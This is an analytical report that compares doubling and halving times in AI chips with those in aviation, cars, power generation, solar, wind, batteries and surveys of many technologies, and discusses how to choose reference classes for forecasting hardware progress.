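# Doubling Times in Computing and Other Industries as Base Rates for Forecasting Hardware

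## What is a doubling time, and what makes one a base rate?

The doubling time of a quantity is the number of years it takes to double at a steady rate of growth. For AI chips, the computing performance a dollar buys doubles in about two years; the research group Epoch AI estimates 1.7 years for the period since 2023. Vaclav Smil's *Moore's Curse*, in IEEE Spectrum, reports that the fuel economy of new American cars rose from 13.5 miles per gallon in 1973 to 37 in 2014, which implies a doubling time of about 28 years.

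Forecasters of AI hardware compare doubling times across industries because they want to know how long the chips' pace is likely to last, and other industries have longer histories. Computing power applies only to computers, so each industry needs its own measure, such as miles per gallon for cars, kilometres per hour for airliners or lumens per watt for lamps. Expressing progress as a doubling time removes these units, so lamps can be compared with chips, but the result still depends on the measure chosen. A carmaker may use a better engine to move a heavier car or accelerate faster instead of improving mileage, and miles per gallon will then show none of the gain. Some measures also have a ceiling. A power plant that already turns 60 percent of its fuel's heat into electricity can never double that figure, because it cannot convert more than 100 percent.

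### From annual rates to doubling times

A quantity with an annual growth rate g multiplies by 1 + g each year, and by (1 + g)^T over T years. Setting that product equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. The denominator, ln(1 + g), is the log rate, which is the growth rate when compounding is continuous instead of yearly.

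| Annual rate | Log rate | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 46.6 years | 1.2-fold |
| 3% | 3.0% | 23.4 years | 1.3-fold |
| 7% | 6.8% | 10.2 years | 2.0-fold |
| 10% | 9.5% | 7.3 years | 2.6-fold |
| 41% | 34.4% | 2.0 years | 31-fold |
| 49% | 39.9% | 1.7 years | 54-fold |

Small differences in doubling time can produce large differences over time. A trend growing 49 percent a year has a doubling time only about three months shorter than one growing 41 percent a year, but if both start at the same level, it is more than 70 percent higher after ten years.

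The annual rate and the log rate are nearly equal when growth is slow, but the gap widens as growth gets faster. Moore's law, the best-known fast trend, shows how easily the two are confused. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady pace. Moore (1965) put the doubling time at one year in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, and Moore (1975) predicted in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that it would lengthen to about two years.

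Smil writes that the doubling time later settled at "about 18 months, or an exponential growth rate of 46 percent a year". The 46 percent is a log rate (0.693 / 1.5), so the phrase "exponential growth rate" is defensible, but the equivalent annual rate is 59 percent. Most readers will take "46 percent a year" for an annual rate, and if they compound it for a decade they will get 44-fold growth instead of the roughly 100-fold growth that doubling every 18 months gives. Confusing the two rates would do no harm for the cars in the same essay, since both are about 2.5 percent.

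The log rate is better than the annual rate for comparing two technologies, because it is inversely proportional to the doubling time. Smil's log rate of 46 percent is about 19 times the 2.5 percent for cars, and the cars' doubling time of 28 years is about 19 times 18 months. The annual rates, 59 percent and 2.5 percent, have a ratio of nearly 24, which doesn't match the ratio of the doubling times.

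Falling costs follow the same arithmetic. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the cost of a technology at time t as

p_t = p_0 · e^(μt)

where p_0 is the starting cost and μ is the log rate, negative when the cost falls. This is the generalized Moore's law, the hypothesis that any technology's cost falls exponentially at a rate of its own. The time the cost takes to halve is ln 2 divided by the size of μ. Percentages can mislead here too: a 41 percent annual rise in performance per dollar and a 29 percent annual fall in the cost of a given performance are one trend, with one log rate and the sign reversed.

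A doubling time also depends on how it is calculated. Smil's car figure uses two endpoints, so a different first year would change it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) instead fits an exponential curve to all its chips at once and takes the doubling time from the slope, so any single chip matters less. Both methods can produce a doubling time even when progress was uneven. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3) comes from a line fitted to twelve quarters, in which performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year.

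### Three quantities that can double

"Computing power doubles every two years" can refer to the performance of one device, to price-performance (the performance an inflation-adjusted dollar buys), or to computing capacity, the combined power of many chips. Moore's law strictly describes a fourth quantity, the number of components on a chip. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* notes that people have extended the law to almost every measure of hardware performance, and Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* presents it as a law about computer power per dollar. The version with an 18-month doubling time refers to computing speed.

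An invented example shows how differently the quantities can grow. Suppose a chip performs 100 units of computing per second and costs $10,000. Buyers spend $1 billion on these chips in a year, which gets them 100,000 chips with a combined capacity of 10 million units per second. Two years later, the new chip performs 400 units per second and costs $20,000 after adjusting for inflation, and buyers spend $4 billion.

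| Quantity | First year | Two years later | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of one chip | 100 units | 400 units | 12 months |
| Price of one chip | $10,000 | $20,000 | 24 months |
| Performance per dollar | 0.01 units | 0.02 units | 24 months |
| Yearly spending | $1 billion | $4 billion | 12 months |
| Capacity sold in the year | 10 million units | 80 million units | 8 months |

Anyone could truthfully report that computing power in this industry doubles every 8, 12 or 24 months, depending on whether they measure total capacity sold, performance per chip or performance per dollar. The figures are consistent because doublings, like other logarithmic measures of growth, can be added and subtracted. Over 24 months, chip performance doubled twice and the price per chip doubled once, so performance per dollar doubled once. Spending doubled twice, so capacity sold doubled three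 times. If buyers had instead cut their spending to $500 million, they would have got 25,000 chips and the same 10 million units of capacity as before, although each chip was four times as fast.

Real chips behave the same way. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that across NVIDIA's datacenter chips since 2007, performance per device at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI work, rose 62 percent a year while launch prices rose 15 percent. Subtracting the log rates gives growth of about 41 percent a year in performance per dollar, which matches their direct measurement.

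These figures are not adjusted for inflation. The adjustment makes little difference for chips, whose performance per dollar Epoch AI finds improving by 49 percent a year in constant dollars and 45 percent in current ones. In a slow industry, it can determine the result. With inflation at 3 percent, a product whose sticker price and performance do not change is improving by 3 percent a year per real dollar, as fast as much of the progress Smil records outside electronics.

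Capacity grows faster than the other two because spending has also been rising. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of November 2026, reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year (an increase of 150 percent), doubling every nine months. Performance per dollar is growing 1.49-fold a year, which implies that spending is growing by about two-thirds a year. That figure is rough because the two trends start in different years. Capacity sold in a quarter also differs from the total capacity in use. When sales growth slows, the total keeps growing faster than sales for a while because most of the older chips are still running.

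Each quantity has a counterpart in other industries. The performance of one chip is like the speed of an airliner, and performance per dollar is like the price of a watt of solar panel. Capacity is like the number of cars or aircraft an industry makes, which can grow quickly while the product hardly changes. Comparing the growth of the world's AI capacity with the mileage of a car would confuse an industry's output with a product's quality. Even comparing price-performance in chips with fuel economy in cars is loose, because miles per gallon leaves out the price of the car.

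### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened across a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished base-rate data from data about the particular case. A publisher, for example, has case data about a new novel's author and plot, and base-rate data about how novels sell. They argued that people rely on case data even when they have little of it. As a remedy, they proposed an "external approach", in which a forecaster treats the problem as one of many and asks how similar cases usually turn out.

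McKinsey Quarterly retells an example from Kahneman's experience. While on a team writing a curriculum, he asked a colleague, Seymour, how similar teams had fared. As far as Seymour could recall, 40 percent had failed, and those that finished took seven to ten years. The team could not have derived these numbers from its own plans.

The first step in the procedure is to choose a class, and Kahneman and Tversky saw that the choice involves a trade. A broad class has many cases, but they may be too mixed to mean much for the one at hand. A narrow class has closer matches, but so few that the new case may fall outside anything seen before. A change of unit sometimes helps: development projects in different technologies are hard to compare in dollars and easier to compare in percentage cost overruns. Doubling times do the same service for cars, lamps and chips. (Kahneman and Tversky offered the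 procedure as a suggestion for better practice, and said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.)

One reason for a chip forecaster to look at other industries is that the record for chips, though long, is only one history. Farmer and Lafond note that yearly data on a single technology often have only 15 or 20 points. A forecaster can use the chip record to work out how fast chips have improved, but needs many histories to learn how often such trends break, and how badly. Farmer and Lafond therefore pooled 53 technologies, made forecasts from the early part of each record, and used the errors to judge how far to trust a forecast for any one of them.

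The forecast depends more on which class chips are assigned to than on any other choice. One option is to treat chips as one technology among dozens. J. Doyne Farmer takes something like this view in Scientific American, where he calls Moore's law "a much more general thing" than a fact about computing, and he has evidence from 62 technologies, including chemicals and solar cells. Many technologies do improve roughly exponentially, as chips do, but most improve much more slowly. A forecaster who took the rate as well as the shape of the curve from a class improving at 3 percent a year would expect performance per dollar to rise 1.3-fold in ten years, compared with 31-fold at the chips' own rate of 41 percent.

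Or chips might belong in a class with a few other information technologies, such as data storage. The case for this class rests partly on hard drives, which also improved exponentially even though, as Farmer and Lafond point out, their performance depends on physics unrelated to transistor density. If two technologies that rely on different physics both improved quickly, the speed may have something to do with handling information. But their progress is not independent. Computers need storage, so demand for one has driven improvement in the other, and a few technologies that improve together provide less evidence than their number suggests.

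The narrowest view puts chips in a reference class of their own. Smil leans toward this view, arguing in IEEE Spectrum that transistor density is no guide to technical progress in general. If he is right, corn yields are presumably no guide to chips either. But a class with one member has no base rate beyond its own past, so a forecaster can't use it to judge how long an unusual run tends to last.

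Farmer and Lafond's method may let us use other industries as evidence about chips without assuming that chips improve as fast as cars. It estimates each technology's rate of improvement from that technology's own history, and assumes only that all technologies vary around their trends by the same kind of random process, some more widely than others. If so, a slow industry is still evidence about how well trends hold, though it is poor evidence about how fast chips will improve. I see nothing in the arithmetic that guarantees this assumption is true of chips, but it is much weaker than assuming that all technologies improve alike.

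The data are also biased because they leave out technologies that failed in the market, as the economist William Nordhaus points out in Scientific American. A class of survivors is a reasonable match for chips, which have survived, but it would make forecasts too optimistic for a new kind of processor that has yet to find buyers.

The weight that slower industries deserve then depends on how predictable rates of improvement are. Kahneman and Tversky held that a forecast should fall between the value the case itself suggests and the average of its class, and that it should be closer to the average when the outcome is less predictable. If technologies that improved quickly in one period usually kept improving quickly in the next, a forecaster can stay near the chips' own two-year doubling time. If they usually slowed, the forecast should move part of the way toward the decades-long doubling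 times of cars and power plants.

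## How fast have aircraft, cars and energy technologies improved?

### Aviation

Large ocean liners travelled at about 35 kilometres per hour in 1900, and the Boeing 707 jet cruised at 885 in 1958. Smil gives both speeds in an essay in IEEE Spectrum and puts the average rise at 5.6 percent a year. That is a log rate, so the speed of intercontinental travel doubled about every 12 years. It has barely risen since. The Boeing 787, an airliner of the 2010s, cruises only a few percent faster than the 707.

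The doubling time for aircraft speed depends almost entirely on the end date. It is 12 years if the calculation ends in 1958, and about 24 if it ends with the 787's first commercial flights in 2011. Neither figure describes the whole record well, because speed rose 25-fold in 58 years and has hardly changed in the nearly 70 years since. Extending the trend in 1958 would have given an airliner speed of about 1,770 kilometres per hour by 1970. Concorde carried passengers faster than that, at about twice the speed of sound, from 1976 to 2003, but airlines retired it without a successor.

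The 12-year figure also spans the shift from steamships to propeller aircraft to jets, so it measures progress in crossing oceans rather than in any one vehicle. Charts collected on the blog Nintil show that the speed of military aircraft levelled off too, while trains and cars kept getting faster.

Airliners have improved in other ways since 1958, above all in fuel efficiency. Hameed and Rutherford (2025), in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, estimated the average fuel burn of each year's new jets from 1960 to 2024, covering about 46,000 aircraft. They modelled how much fuel each design burns to carry a tonne one kilometre, using standard seating and loads so that differences between airlines would not affect the result. They count a passenger with baggage as 100 kilograms, so for a passenger jet a tonne-kilometre equals ten passenger-kilometres, and fuel burn per tonne-kilometre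 and per passenger-kilometre improve at the same rate.

Average fuel burn fell 43 percent between 1970 and 2024, or about 1 percent a year, for a halving time of about 67 years. Starting in 1960 raises the rate to 1.4 percent and shortens the halving time to 49 years, but Hameed and Rutherford advise caution about the longer period because their model covers only 32 percent of the passenger aircraft delivered in the 1960s. An earlier analysis by the ICCT, the research group where both work, similarly found that efficiency, measured by fuel per seat-kilometre, roughly doubled between 1960 and 2010, with substantial gains in only two of the five decades.

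The gains are uneven because they come mostly with new aircraft types. Each generation has burned about 15 percent less fuel than the one it replaced, so halving fuel burn takes a little more than four generations. In the 1980s, when the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A320 entered service, fuel burn fell 2.8 percent a year. It fell 3.5 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, then rose slightly from 2020 to 2024, when only four new types appeared and made up 1 percent of deliveries. Zheng and Rutherford (2020) had warned of a slowdown in the previous edition of the study, *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, because they expected only one new model. The next decade looks similar, since Boeing plans no new type beyond the 777X until the mid-2030s and Airbus does not expect to certify a successor to the A320neo family until after 2035.

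Average fuel burn depends on the mix of aircraft that airlines buy as well as on new types. In the late 1990s, 32 new types entered service, more than in any other five-year period, yet average fuel burn fell by only 0.2 percent a year. Airlines were then buying many regional jets, which are small and burn more fuel per tonne carried. A measure from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, adjusts for cabin size and fell by 1.1 percent a year over the same period, so aircraft of a given size were improving faster than the average did.

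Manufacturers quote larger gains. Boeing's *Fuel efficiency through the jet age* reports that fuel per journey has fallen 80 percent since the 1960s, which would mean a halving time of roughly 26 years. Fuel per journey can also fall when airlines fill more seats or fly more direct routes. Hameed and Rutherford hold such factors constant, so their estimate is the better measure of the aircraft itself.

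The closest counterpart to a chip's performance per dollar would be the real cost of flying a passenger one kilometre, which none of these figures measures. That cost depends on wages, aircraft prices and how full the cabin is, as well as on fuel. Zheng and Rutherford put fuel at about a quarter of airlines' operating expenses, so if fuel prices stayed the same, halving fuel burn would cut the cost of a flight by only about an eighth.

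### Cars

Smil's 28-year doubling time for cars leaves out SUVs and pickups, a large omission now that American buyers prefer them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected data on every new model since 1975, and EPA (2026) reports that SUVs classed as trucks make up half of all new vehicles. It also reports that average fuel economy across all new vehicles rose from 13.1 miles per gallon in 1975 to a record 27.2 in model year 2024. The agency puts the rise at 106 percent, which implies a doubling time of about 47 years.

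Adding the latest EPA figure to Smil's series would be a mistake, because the two probably measure mileage differently. Smil gives 37 miles per gallon for passenger cars in 2014. He does not name his source, but the figure is probably one that carmakers reported to show that they met federal standards. EPA's average of 33.5 for sedans and wagons in 2024 is an estimate of mileage in real driving, and EPA warns against comparing its estimates with those compliance values. Combining them would make cars appear to have gotten worse since 2014 and lengthen Smil's doubling time from 28 to 39 years, but some of that change would come from the difference in tests.

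The shift toward SUVs has held down average mileage, just as regional jets held down the average for aircraft. Mileage has more than doubled since 1975 for every type of vehicle except pickups. Average mileage rose quickly until the early 1980s while cars got lighter and less powerful, then fell slightly over about twenty years as weight and horsepower increased. Since 2004, mileage, weight and horsepower have generally risen together. Mileage has increased 41 percent in that time, which corresponds to a doubling time of 40 years.

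Engines kept improving during the twenty years when mileage slipped. In Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, the economist Christopher Knittel estimated how much, using data on nearly every model sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006. His basic equation is

ln(mpg) = T_t + β₁ ln(weight) + β₂ ln(horsepower) + β₃ ln(torque) + other features + error

The coefficients β measure how much mileage a carmaker gives up for more weight or power within any one year. Among passenger cars, a 10 percent cut in weight is associated with just over 4 percent more mileage, and a 10 percent cut in horsepower with 2.7 percent more. The term T_t, which has a separate value for each year, measures how far mileage has risen for a car of unchanged weight and power. Knittel uses this rise to measure technical progress.

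If vehicles had kept their 1980 size and power, fuel economy could have risen nearly 60 percent between 1980 and 2006, a doubling time of about 38 years. It actually rose 15 percent, a doubling time of about 129 years, because carmakers used most of the progress to sell heavier and faster cars. The MIT Energy Initiative reports that average weight rose 26 percent and horsepower 107 percent, and that without those increases vehicles would have reached about 37 miles per gallon instead of 27.

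Knittel's 60 percent estimate may overstate technological progress, which matters for comparisons with chips. He wanted to hold constant what manufacturers spent on fuel-saving technology, but he had no data on their costs. If they spent more per car over time, some of the 60 percent came from that extra spending rather than from progress. He tested several proxies for this spending and concluded that the bias is probably small.

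Knittel's trade-offs also allow a rough correction for the longer record. EPA's *Light-Duty Vehicle Trends Since 1975 (Text Only)* reports that horsepower rose 98 percent and weight 9 percent from 1975 to 2024. Applying his passenger-car figures to those changes suggests that mileage at constant weight and power rose about 2.5-fold, with a doubling time of about 37 years instead of 47. The close match with his own 38 years may be partly luck, because the calculation applies estimates from petrol cars of 1980 to 2006 to a period that includes electric ones. Still, the result suggests that poor measurement accounts for only a small part of the gap between cars and chips.

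Much of the recent improvement in American mileage has come from switching to electric cars and plug-in hybrids. EPA converts the electricity they use into an equivalent amount of petrol, leaving out the fuel burned at the power station. On that basis, Tesla's cars average 117 miles per gallon. From 2019 to 2024, the average for all new vehicles rose from 24.9 to 27.2 miles per gallon, a pace that would double it in 39 years. Without electric cars and plug-in hybrids, it rose from 24.6 to 25.6, and at that pace doubling would take 87 years. Seven manufacturers whose averages rose overall had falling averages when EPA excluded those vehicles.

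### Power plants, lamps, steel and corn

Replacement matters in power generation as well. Smil calculates in IEEE Spectrum that the efficiency of steam turbogenerators in turning heat into electricity rose about 1.5 percent a year during the twentieth century, a doubling time of 46 years. If he ends the series with the combined-cycle plants of 2000, which join gas turbines to steam boilers, the rate is 1.8 percent and the doubling time 39 years. Compounded over a century, 1.8 percent a year is a sixfold gain, enough to take a plant from 10 percent efficiency to 60. That rate cannot continue for another century, because efficiency cannot exceed 100 percent.

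Lighting has improved faster. Smil finds that between 1881 and 2014 the light produced per watt rose 2.6 percent a year for indoor lamps, doubling every 27 years, and 3.1 percent a year for outdoor lamps, doubling every 22 years. Low-pressure sodium lamps were the most efficient outdoor type. These rates are slow compared with those of chips, but over 133 years they compound to gains of about 30-fold and 60-fold.

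His other two cases are more basic products, corn and steel. US corn yields have risen 2 percent a year since 1950, doubling in about 35 years. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell from about 50 gigajoules in 1950 to less than 20 in 2010, which he puts at 1.7 percent a year, a halving time of 41 years.

### Solar, wind, batteries and nuclear power

Solar power has become cheaper much faster than any of these technologies became more efficient. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, reports figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which tracks project costs worldwide. The cost of building a large solar plant fell 88 percent between 2010 and 2025, a halving time of 4.9 years. That cost covers the whole installation, including wiring, mounting and labour as well as the solar modules.

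Another measure of solar's progress is the levelised cost of its electricity, which is the cost of building and running a plant over its lifetime divided by the electricity it produces. For solar, the two measures agree closely. TaiyangNews' *IRENA*, a trade-press summary of the agency's findings, reports that levelised cost has fallen 89 percent since 2010, equivalent to halving every 4.7 years.

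The choice of measure matters much more for wind. IRENA's figure for the installed cost of onshore wind has fallen 55 percent since 2010, according to NewsBase, so it halves in 12 or 13 years. Electricity from onshore wind has become 71 percent cheaper, with a halving time of about 8 years. The difference must come from something other than cheaper construction, such as turbines that produce more electricity for their rated power, lower running costs or cheaper loans. The cost of electricity is therefore the better measure of what a dollar buys, while installed cost is better for tracking improvements in turbine manufacturing, although it too includes things besides the turbine. Electricity from offshore wind has become 63 percent cheaper, with a halving time of 10 or 11 years.

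The fall in solar's levelized cost of electricity (LCOE) has recently paused, but installed costs still fell, for the fifteenth year. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that LCOE rose by one dollar from the year before, while TaiyangNews reports no change. IRENA expects solar and onshore wind to keep getting cheaper through 2035, but more slowly than in the past decade. NewsBase reports that, for solar plants with enough battery storage to supply power around the clock, IRENA projects that costs will fall by about 30 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2035. If those falls are measured from 2025, costs would drop by less than half in ten years, whereas solar and batteries have each halved in cost about every four or five years until now.

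Lithium-ion batteries have improved faster than any other technology here. The research firm BloombergNEF surveys battery pack prices each year. *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher, 2025) gives the average price, adjusted for inflation, as $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025. The price fell 93 percent over that period, halving every four years.

Prices then rose to an average of $117 in the firm's December 2026 survey. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the comparable 2025 figure as $111. The firm has presumably restated the earlier figure of $108 in newer dollars, since the difference is about a year's inflation. Including 2026 lengthens the halving time since 2010 from 4.0 to about 4.4 years.

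It was only the second annual increase since the survey began, and most of the causes BloombergNEF names have little to do with battery technology. In *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, Kothari lists American tariffs, tax changes in China and soaring demand for batteries that store power for the grid and for data centres. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery supply chain research, told Kothari that such pressures typically do not change the trend over five or ten years.

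The average price of grid batteries fell 45 percent in 2025 and rose 23 percent in 2026. Extrapolating from either year alone would give an absurd forecast. Over the two years, the price fell by about a third, slightly faster than the long-run trend for all battery packs.

The large drop in 2025 deserves as much suspicion as the rise in 2026. McKerracher writes that China had far more capacity to make these batteries than the market needed, and that competition was intense. Prices can fall below what a healthy industry would charge, so a price series reflects both technical progress and the state of the market. McKerracher does not think thin margins explain the overall decline, since margins slipped only slightly in early 2025. IRENA's cost figures also show a large decline. Dardour and Zamora (2026) put the installed cost of a grid battery that can run at full power for four hours at about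 $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, some 95 percent less than in 2010. That is a halving time of about three and a half years.

By contrast, the real cost of building a nuclear reactor in the United States rose even as the industry gained experience, so it has no halving time, and μ is positive in the formula for the generalized Moore's law. Nintil also lists the cost of developing each newly approved drug among the trends that have worsened. A reference class made up only of technologies that became cheaper would make steady improvement look more certain than it is.

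### How well does Smil's range hold up?

Smil concludes in IEEE Spectrum that most technologies outside microchips improve by 1.5 to 3 percent a year, and that their costs fall at the same pace. At those rates, performance doubles every 23 to 46 years. He says these rates are lower than Moore's law "by an order of magnitude".

| Technology and measure | Period | Change | Years to double (or halve, for costs and fuel) |
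|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance and physical efficiency** | | | |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 35 to 885 km/h | 12 |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | since 1958 | up a few percent | no doubling |
| Fuel per tonne-km, new jets | 1970–2024 | down 43% | 67 |
| Miles per gallon, new US cars without SUVs and pickups | 1973–2014 | 13.5 to 37 | 28 |
| Miles per gallon, all new US vehicles | 1975–2024 | up 106% | 47 |
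| The same, at constant weight and power | 1980–2006 | up nearly 60% | 38 |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 1900–2000 | 1.5% a year | 46 |
| The same, ending with combined-cycle plants | 1900–2000 | 1.8% a year | 39 |
| Light per watt, indoor | 1881–2014 | 2.6% a year | 27 |
| Light per watt, outdoor | 1881–2014 | 3.1% a year | 22 |
| US corn yields | since 1950 | 2% a year | 35 |
| Energy per tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | 50 to under 20 GJ | 41 |
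| **Cost or price** | | | |
| Onshore wind, installed | since 2010 | down 55% | 12–13 |
| Onshore wind, electricity | 2010–2025 | down 71% | 8 |
| Offshore wind, electricity | 2010–2025 | down 63% | 10–11 |
| Solar plants, installed | 2010–2025 | down 88% | 5 |
| Solar electricity | 2010–2025 | down 89% | 5 |
| Lithium-ion battery packs | 2010–2026 | down 92% | 4 |
| US nuclear plants, construction | since the late 1960s | rose | no halving |

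His range is about right for the upper part of the table. Travel speed grew much faster than the range before 1958 and has hardly grown since. Jet fuel burn has improved more slowly than the range, and the mileage of all new American vehicles falls just below it. Every rate in the lower part of the table is outside the range, and most are above it. Solar costs have fallen at a log rate of about 14 percent a year and battery prices at about 16 percent, five times as fast as the top of his range.

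Smil credits smaller and cheaper electronic components with progress in photovoltaic cells and light-emitting diodes, so he would presumably count solar power as part of the microchip world. Solar cells are semiconductors, often made from silicon, as chips are. But manufacturers don't shrink solar cells to fit more of them on a panel, because a smaller cell catches less sunlight. And his argument doesn't apply to batteries, which store energy by chemical reactions, or to wind turbines. Jessika Trancik, who compared 62 industries with her colleagues, told MIT News that information technologies improve the fastest, but that many energy technologies also show "sustained exponential improvement".

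More importantly, the two parts of the table measure different things. Smil's examples are all physical quantities, such as speed, yield or light per watt. Even his steel figure, which he calls an energy cost, is in gigajoules. He asserts that costs decline at the same pace but gives no example in dollars. The dollar figures for solar, wind and batteries contradict that claim, but not his findings about physical performance. Solar would be among the slow technologies if it were measured only by efficiency. A panel that turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity cannot double its efficiency more than twice, and most of solar's progress has been in making panels and plants more cheaply.

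Apart from travel speed, Smil's series cover 41 to 133 years, while the solar and battery series cover about fifteen years of rapid growth in young industries. Stoikou told Kothari that steep price drops are typical of an early stage, and BloombergNEF expects prices to fall more gradually from now on. Aircraft speed shows that a fast period can mislead forecasters when it ends. But fifteen years is longer than the ten-year forecasts that concern buyers of AI hardware, so a fast period of that length matters to them.

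How much faster chips have improved than other technologies depends greatly on which part of the table is used. Chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years, a log rate of about 34 percent a year. It belongs with the prices in the lower part of the table, and has improved a little more than twice as fast as battery packs and about two and a half times as fast as solar plants. It has improved more than twenty times as fast as the mileage of all new American vehicles, but mileage is a physical measure.

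## What do surveys of many technologies show?

Judging how unusual a two-year doubling time is requires data on more than a handful of industries. Researchers have assembled larger collections since the 1970s, four of which cover between 14 and 1,757 technologies each. The typical technology in these four takes five to ten years to double its performance or halve its cost. In each collection, a minority of technologies, mostly in electronics, take two years or less.

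### Do newer technologies improve faster?

In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (1979), John Lienhard, a mechanical engineer at the University of Kentucky, compared 14 technologies to find out whether technical progress had sped up. The oldest was the mechanical clock. He used only measures that engineers clearly wanted to improve and that were limited by ingenuity rather than nature. He excluded the height of buildings and the length of ships because he doubted that anyone pursues size for its own sake.

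He supposed that engineers and their customers come to expect a certain proportional improvement in a device over a working life of about 30 years. If quality Q multiplies by n in that time, then

Q = Q_0 · n^((t − t_0)/30)

Lienhard reported each rate as a time constant, which is the number of years quality takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). It equals 30/ln n, where n is the factor by which quality grows in 30 years. Multiplying the time constant by ln 2, or about 0.69, gives the doubling time.

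| Technology | Measure | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 34 |
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 31 |
| Steam power | Thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 23 |
| Drilled wells | Depth | 1841–1962 | 22 |
| Human flight | Height | 1792–1961 | 21 |
| Diving vehicles | Depth | 1865–1960 | 17 |
| Incandescent lamps | Light per watt | 1880–1960 | 11 |
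| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 9 |
| Refrigeration | Coldness (inverse temperature) | 1860–1936 | 7 |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | Height | 1926–1957 | 3 |
| Radio | Broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 2.1 |
| Particle accelerators | Particle energy | 1930–1960 | 1.8 |
| Integrated circuits | Components per circuit | 1959–1976 | 1.0 |
| Computers | Speed of addition | 1945–1970 | 0.8 |

The median doubling time is about ten years. Many of these series track records rather than products people could buy. The land speed series, for example, ends with Craig Breedlove's 1965 run at about 600 miles per hour. The doubling time for lamps also looks too short. Doubling every 11 years from 1880 would have made lamps about 140 times as efficient by 1960, whereas Smil's figures for indoor lamps imply a gain of about 30-fold by 2014. Lienhard had read that rate off a curve in someone else's paper.

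He concluded that a technology improves at the same rate throughout its life. His best example was land transport, whose speed records kept rising at the same rate even after aircraft had overtaken it. But he exempted any technology that was "completed", meaning that further inventions could no longer improve it indefinitely, or "replaced" by a device of a different character. Steam-plant efficiency flattened after about 1850, so he counted it as complete. Height records barely rose between the first balloon flights of 1783 and the 1920s, but he still counted them as support for his conclusion, as a technology that had been "put-on-the shelf".

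These exemptions are so broad that hardly any plateau could refute the claim, and a forecaster would have to know in advance when a technology would be complete. Plateaus are also common. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) identifies 18 plateaus by eye in 11 data series, alongside 23 periods of progress that lasted 20 years on average.

Chips are a counterexample that neither exemption covers, because the integrated circuit had been neither completed nor replaced when its rate of improvement fell by about half. In Lienhard's data, the number of components on a circuit doubled every year until 1976. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives a rate for transistors on a microprocessor, based on data from 1972 to 2006, that corresponds to a doubling time of 1.9 years. Microprocessors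 are only one kind of chip, but the slowdown matches the one Moore had predicted in 1975, four years before Lienhard published.

Lienhard's bolder claim was that each new generation of technologies improves faster than the last. He plotted the time constants against the year in which each technology began. They stayed near 40 years for technologies that began before the 1830s and then fell along a curve:

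time constant = 40 · e^(−(s − 1832)/35.8)

where s is the starting year. On this curve, a technology that starts 25 years after another has half its doubling time. Lienhard's explanation was that technology had begun to "breed more technology", helped by the rise of industrial research laboratories. He worked out that, if the trend continued, devices invented in 1979 would improve by a factor of e every eight months, or about 5 million-fold in a decade. The corresponding doubling time is five and a half months.

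Five of the technologies in Triulzi and Magee's data have records that begin between 1980 and 1991, and all five improved more slowly than Lienhard's curve predicts. For those years, the curve predicts doubling times of four or five months. Optical telecommunication, the fastest of the five, took 13 months to double. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) took about 17, 3D printing 22, optical data storage 31 and camera sensors 53. Some of these technologies are older than their records, but moving a starting date back ten years lengthens the predicted doubling time by only a third.

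The curve probably failed because of its most recent technologies. Only four of the 14 began after 1920: rockets, particle accelerators, computers and integrated circuits. Lienhard therefore could not separate the effect of being new from the effect of being electronic. A weaker version of his idea has some support. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) found that among 28 technologies, those with more recent patents tended to improve faster. But newness alone is not a reason to forecast a shorter doubling time for a new kind of processor than for today's chips.

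### How fast do costs fall?

Lienhard's measures are all physical. The largest collection of cost data is Farmer and Lafond's table of 66 technologies. Most of the data comes from the Performance Curve Database of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, which Bela Nagy and collaborators built from published sources. Farmer and Lafond tested their forecasting method on the 53 technologies that showed a statistically significant fall in cost.

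The median log rate of cost decline among the 53 technologies is about 7 percent a year, which halves costs in ten years. This rate is more than twice the top of Smil's range for technologies outside microchips.

The distribution has a large gap in it. Five technologies are far ahead of the rest:

| Technology | Log rate of cost decline | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 84% | 0.8 |
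| Hard disk drives | 58% | 1.2 |
| Transistors | 50% | 1.4 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 45% | 1.5 |
| Laser diodes | 36% | 1.9 |
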